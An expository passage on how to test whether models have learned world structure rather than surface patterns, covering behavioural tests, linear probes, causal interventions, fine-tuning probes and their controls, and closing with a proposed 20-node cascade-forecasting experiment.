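Structural models can also fail badly. Memon and colleagues tested several conventional epidemic models on Omicron data outside the range used for fitting. One of them, epidemia, had an average error of 0.86 when they fitted it to each outbreak separately. The error fell to 0.28 when they first estimated the effect of restrictions from all the training data. Both versions contained equations for how the disease spreads, so the equations alone did not guarantee a good forecast.

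Training several versions of a model and measuring how far they disagree can help detect uncertain predictions. Memon and colleagues did this with five versions of EpiWorld's prediction network and found that larger disagreements usually meant larger errors. But the predicted ranges were too narrow, and those meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only about 68 per cent of the time. A single number can be especially misleading when a system is close to the point where cascades keep growing. If R is known only to lie between 0.8 and 0.9, the forecast should be a range of 5 to 10 expected failures.

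## How to design a test that separates structure from surface patterns

Each of the four main kinds of test for structure can pass a model that hasn't learned the structure or fail one that has. They err for different reasons, so a good design combines them. For a model that forecasts cascades, the obvious test is to adapt it to events from a known network, change a link, and compare its new forecast with the true result. The model could pass by using a shortcut that happens to fit the change, or fail because the prompt described the change in an unfamiliar way.

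| Test | What a good result establishes | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour under changed conditions | The outputs are right under the changes tried | A shortcut gives the same answers | The model has the structure but does not apply it in this format |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | A simple readout can recover the state | The input already contained the information in an easy form, or the probe learned the task itself | The model encodes the state in a form that the probe cannot read |
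| Causal intervention | Changing some internal activity changes the output as the structure predicts | The intervention creates a connection that the model never uses | Other parts of the model compensate |
| Adaptation to many small datasets | The model generalises by state when it learns something new | Fine-tuning teaches the structure | Fine-tuning damages the structure |

### Behaviour under changed conditions

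Behavioural tests measure what users care about, and they work on closed models. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested language models on altered versions of familiar tasks and interpreted their errors as a failure to learn how the state of the world affects the answer.

Passing a test is weak evidence unless the tester has looked hard for failures. Balogh and Jelasity found failures in all of their chess models by searching for difficult positions, and even an unsuccessful search would not have proved that a model always follows the rules. A tester should also not expect a model to reproduce every valid sequence, although producing only valid ones is possible in theory. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result that no learner can recover a language exactly from examples alone, even when its rules are simple.

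An agent can also succeed at a task with a poor model of the world. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that encode what they observe as a list of numbers and predict how those numbers will change after each action. They used simple tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart. When one of the agents, TD-MPC2, learned from images, its predictions for the pole and for a pendulum were almost worthless, yet it earned high rewards. When the researchers removed the components that chose its actions and estimated its rewards, and planned with its world model alone, its rewards fell sharply.

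Failures can also mislead, because the answer format may affect the result more than the rule does. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained small transformers to add up numbers and give the remainder after division by 5. For sequences of up to 20 numbers, the transformers needed about 1,700 examples if they read the whole sequence before writing out the running totals, but about 2 million if they had to give each total as soon as they read the number. A tester who tried only the second format might have concluded that transformers could not learn the rule.

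### Linear probes

A probe shows what a model represents at one moment, not whether the model can predict what will happen next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact state in a cart-pole task but added errors to its predictions. As the errors grew, the planner's rewards fell, but probes still recovered the state perfectly. Vafa and colleagues also point out that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and a probe cannot show which of them the model uses.

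Probes can also miss features, as they did in Othello-GPT when researchers looked for black and white discs instead of "mine" and "yours". *Representation biases* (2025) gives one reason some features are harder to find. A network can represent a nonlinear feature in several non-equivalent ways, which spreads the feature over more dimensions. Methods that pick out the largest patterns in the activations then tend to miss it.

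### Causal interventions

An intervention that changes the output can be weaker evidence than it seems. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that searching for the right place to intervene can create an effect that the model never produces by itself. A parasite feature combines one direction in the activations that separates the inputs with another that changes the output, although the model does not connect the two.

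Suppose a model stores two numbers for the subject of a sentence. The first is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. The second is −1 for both words, and the verb becomes plural if this number rises above 0. A tester transfers information from "woman" to "man", but only along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The words differ by (4, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2). Adding it to "man", at (−2, −1), gives (0, 1), which makes the verb plural. The model now appears to use gender to choose the verb, even though the number that differs between "man" and "woman" has no effect on the verb.

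Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in Pythia, a small open language model, and found a more plausible example in Llama 3.1. People carry a one into the tens column when they add 27 and 64, but not when they add 18 and 11. When the researchers transferred the supposed "carry" signal from 18 + 11 to 27 + 64, Llama's answer changed from 91 to 81, as it would if the model carried ones. But deleting the two directions used in the transfer reduced its addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needed them.

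More flexible searches make this problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently flexible search can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In its experiments, such searches achieved perfect scores on a grammatical task even in language models with random weights.

Interventions can also understate a component's importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers deleted one attention layer, another layer's effect increased and partly made up for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that deletion can therefore also mislead researchers about what the deleted component did. The paper on the addition experiment acknowledges that such compensation could explain part of its result.

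### Adaptation to many small datasets

The inductive bias probe fine-tunes a model on new tasks to test how it generalises. But fine-tuning can teach the model the structure during the test, or damage what it had already learned. Internò and colleagues argue that fine-tuning caused such damage in the orbit model.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show how to reduce this problem. They pre-trained small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning data, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. They tested generalisation on questions that mixed cities from both groups.

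After ordinary fine-tuning, most models did well on new questions of the familiar kind, with a median accuracy of 0.89, whether or not they could answer the mixed ones. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that limited how fast the models' representations of the cities could change. Accuracy on familiar questions then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with generalisation rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Models with a poor map of the cities had apparently rebuilt it during ordinary fine-tuning to fit the familiar questions. Comparing results with and without the penalty therefore helps show whether a model relied on what it had learned in pre-training.

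### Controls for probes and interventions

A high probe score may reflect the probe's own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by giving each distinct word a random part of speech and keeping it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Difference |
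|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one could have reached almost the same score by memorising. The test can detect this only because each word keeps the same random label throughout. If the researchers had given each occurrence of a word its own random label, memorising would not have helped on new sentences, and even a probe that memorised everything would have seemed trustworthy.

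The shuffled labels must also preserve any shortcut the tester wants to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting a piece of internal activity from a model's written reasoning would help it reach the right answer. Activity from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by recognising how early a piece came. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among pieces from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat this control.

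Random labels can also make a good probe look bad. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74 per cent on randomly assigned parts of speech, although other evidence suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The model's activations may already identify each word, which would make the random labels easier to learn.

A second control is to train a probe on the raw input, which shows how much of the information was available before the model processed it. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated a study that had predicted the locations of places from Llama 2's activations, but used fixed word vectors instead, which summarise the words that tend to appear near each name. The vectors accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in location, compared with about 90 per cent for Llama 2. Much of Llama 2's advantage came from putting places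 in the right country. Every method ordered places poorly within countries, whereas we would expect a detailed map to order them well.

Running the test on an untrained copy of the model shows what score the architecture and the test produce without learning. Vafa and colleagues scored their transformer on treating equal states alike. Pre-training raised this score from 0.27 to 0.48 on the five-position line but did not raise it in Othello, where the score was higher. Interventions need the same control because they have achieved perfect scores in networks with random weights. They also need a deletion test, which compares the effect of removing the feature with that of removing random directions, to check whether the model relies on the feature in normal use.

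### Controls for adaptation

A model may fail to learn a new task because the labels were insufficient, which the tester can check with an oracle like the one in the orbit experiments. Yang and Park gave the model itself the true coordinates of every city during training, and accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they assigned the coordinates to the wrong cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the improvement came from the correct map and not from the extra input. Because an oracle starts with the true state, the tester should also compare the model with a conventional statistical method that receives the same data.

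The fine-tuning data must also be too broad for a shortcut to fit, unlike the orbit data with only one star. If every cascade in a training set began at the same node, a model could learn how often each node fails and ignore the links.

Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a result is due to chance. Yang and Park pre-trained 278 copies of a model, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. The copies had almost the same pre-training loss, but their accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The pre-training seed generally mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. Pre-training a large model hundreds of times is impractical, so a tester should at least use several base models. Fine-tuning seeds still matter on some tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks and found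 that accuracy varied widely on some and hardly at all on others.

Invented names prevent a model from answering with facts it memorised in pre-training. Yang and Park identified cities only by codes such as "p_6400". Even nonsense names may have associations, so it is safer to reassign them at random for each run.

### Limits that controls cannot remove

Different world models can fit the same data, as the two possible networks of firms A, B and C did. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) notes that recovering a hidden state from observations is generally impossible without further assumptions. But some differences between models don't matter. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) treats two models as equivalent if they differ only in ways that preserve meaning, such as the order or units of their variables.

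Other ambiguities matter when someone wants to intervene. *DSReg* (2026) describes a household robot whose representation mixes together the positions of a cup and a knife. The representation may predict well, but changing one of its numbers to move the cup could also move the knife.

An agent's reward may not show how well it models its environment. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the image-based TD-MPC2 agent the true speeds of the cart and pole, a measure of how well it predicted its own future representations rose from 30 to 81 per cent at ten steps, but its reward hardly changed. A version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks showed no correlation across them between prediction and reward. The researchers go too far in saying that none of the agents solved its task by modelling the environment faithfully, because a version of another agent, LeWM, that received the true state predicted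 the cart and pole almost perfectly for 30 steps and solved the task.

The tester also has to know which structure to look for. An inductive bias probe compares a model with one proposed set of states, so a low score suggests only that the model hasn't learned those states. A model that traces ellipses, for example, could fail a test for Newtonian forces.

Finally, results from small artificial domains may not apply to large models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose simple tasks because a model that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on harder ones, but they warn that success on simple tasks does not imply success elsewhere. Failures do not always apply to large models either, because these models have seen far more varied data and may fail on one format but succeed on another. Yang and Park repeated one of their experiments on Pythia models with up to 410 million weights, but these are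 still far smaller than the leading models.

### A proposed test on a 20-node network

The design below is a proposal for testing a forecaster of cascades. Nobody has run it, and the numbers are suggestions.

The artificial network has 20 nodes with invented names and 40 one-way links. Each link has its own probability of passing on a failure, between 0.1 and 0.8. A cascade begins when one node fails. In each round, every node that has just failed has one chance to bring down each node it links to. The record lists the nodes that fail in each round because the order helps to tell networks apart. There are about a million possible sets of failed nodes (2²⁰), too many for a model to memorise an answer for each.

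The tester generates 20,000 cascades, with starting points spread evenly over all the nodes. If a node fails in a fifth of them, there are about 4,000 chances to observe each of its links, which is enough to estimate a probability to within about one percentage point. The tester gets the true risks by simulating each test condition 100,000 times.

Every record begins with a notice about the network. Half of the notices say that nothing has changed, and the rest say that someone has cut a link or protected a node so that it cannot fail. Without this variety, a model might learn to ignore the notices, as the Sokoban models ignored the names of the moves. The training notices mention changes to only half of the links and half of the nodes, and the test uses the other half. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) recommends testing on interventions that differ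 from those used in training, and predicts that models without an explicit structure will handle familiar changes but do much worse on new ones.

**Predictions made in advance.** In one part of the network, Velm can bring down Tarb (80 per cent) and Osk (60 per cent), and each of those can bring down Dorn (50 per cent). Dorn can bring down Penn. If Velm fails first and no other routes lead to Dorn, Dorn's risk is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.5)(1 − 0.6 × 0.5), or 58 per cent. The table compares the true risk, which a structural model should forecast, with the forecasts of three shortcuts. The first ignores the notice. The second lowers every forecast by 15 points after any change. The third responds only to cuts in links that lead directly to Dorn.

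| Change | True risk to Dorn | Ignores changes | General caution | Direct links only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Cut Tarb → Dorn | 30% | 58% | 43% | 30% |
| Cut Velm → Tarb | 30% | 58% | 43% | 58% |
| Protect Osk | 40% | 58% | 43% | 58% |
| Cut Dorn → Penn | 58% | 58% | 43% | 58% |

Average error would be a poor measure here. Over the four changes, general caution is wrong by 11 points on average and the model that ignores changes by 18.5, although neither can tell which changes matter. It is better to fit a line to the changes in the forecasts:

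predicted change = a + b × true change.

A structural model has a = 0 and b = 1. A model that ignores changes has a = 0 and b = 0, and one that only shows general caution has a = −15 and b = 0. The model that uses only direct links has b ≈ 0.5, so the tester should also report results by the number of links between the change and the node in question. Before the test begins, the tester might decide to call a result structural only if b is at least 0.8 and a is within 3 points of zero, including for changes two or more links away.

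A structural model should also make the same forecast when different changes have the same effect. Cutting either of Tarb's links leaves Dorn with a risk of 30 per cent, so the model should forecast the same risk for Dorn in both cases. It should still forecast different risks for Tarb, whose risk is 0 per cent in one case and 80 per cent in the other.

For fine-tuning, the tester uses three open base models, three networks and five random seeds, for a total of 45 runs. Each base model also needs an untrained copy, and some runs should limit changes to the model's representations, as Yang and Park did. The tester can get one forecast by asking the model for a percentage and another by counting the failures in 1,000 cascades that the model generates. If the two forecasts disagree, the answer format may be causing errors. The analysis should treat each network as a single case, because thousands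 of questions about one network do not make up for testing only one.

A prompt has room for fewer records. With 1,000 of them, the typical error in a link's probability is already about 3.5 points, even for a perfect statistician. The tester should compare four prompts:

- the names alone, which should give no useful forecasts
- the records
- the records with a complete list of links and probabilities
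- the records with worked examples from other invented networks

The third prompt tests whether a model can use a structure it did not have to discover. The fourth may help a model apply what it has worked out, as demonstrations did with word grids. Two references answer the same questions. One calculates the answers from the true links, and the other estimates the links from the model's own records. If the second reference fails, the data were insufficient and the test can't be used to judge the model.

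The tester also fine-tunes copies of the adapted model on 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, with random labels that depend only on the state. In this network, two records with the same notice have the same state if the same nodes are down and the same ones have just failed, regardless of the order of earlier failures. The tester then computes the inductive bias probe's two scores and compares them with those of an untrained copy.

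To look inside the model, the tester trains linear probes to predict whether a working route remains between two nodes. The model has to infer this, whereas the text already lists the failed nodes, so a probe that finds those is weak evidence of learned structure. The tester trains the probes on familiar changes, tests them on new ones, and compares them with probes on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the model. Because the starting node alone can reveal a lot, the tester shuffles the control labels only among cascades that begin at the same node.

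For the intervention, the tester takes two prompts that are identical except for the notice. One says that someone has cut the link from Velm to Tarb, and the other names a cut that has no effect on Dorn. Transferring the route signal from the first prompt to the second should lower Dorn's forecast from 58 to 30 per cent and Tarb's from 80 to 0, while Osk's stays at 60. To rule out a parasite feature, the tester then deletes the signal in ordinary prompts. If the model uses the signal, the notices should then change the forecasts less, and deleting random directions should have a smaller effect. Repeating the deletion across several layers reduces the risk that later layers compensate.

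**Interpreting the results.** The table assumes that the controls worked and that the statistical reference answered the same questions correctly.

| Forecasts after new changes | Can a probe read the routes? | Does changing the signal change the forecasts as predicted? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Yes | The model learned the structure and uses it |
| Right | Yes | No | The model uses the structure in another form, or other parts compensate |
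| Right | No | Not tested | The probe missed the structure, or the model has a shortcut that the tester did not foresee |
| Wrong | Yes | Yes | The model uses the structure incompletely, perhaps only for nearby links |
| Wrong | Yes | No | The model represents the structure but does not use it, like the planners whose probes were more accurate than their outputs |
| Wrong | No | Not tested | The model learned a surface pattern, or encodes the structure in a form that neither test detected |

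The small datasets add information about how the model handles new tasks. A model that forecasts cascades well but scores poorly on these datasets may not be able to answer a different question about the same network, such as which node to repair first. Poor forecasts with good scores would suggest that the model groups records by state but has learned the wrong probabilities or has trouble expressing its forecasts.

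Comparing results across the prompts helps locate a failure. If a model succeeds only when the prompt lists the links, it can apply the structure but could not discover it from the records. If worked examples are enough, the model had probably learned the links but not applied them, although the tester should repeat the test with shuffled records to check for a shortcut. If a model fails even with the full list, it cannot do the calculation in that format, so its other failures are little evidence of what it learned from the records.

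A good result would apply to networks of about this size in which failures spread in this way. The next step would be to repeat the test with 10 and 40 nodes and with longer cascades. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the amount of data a transformer needs grows quickly with the number of states and the sequence length, and that transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each length. A model could therefore pass at 20 nodes and fail at 40, even though failures spread by the same rule.
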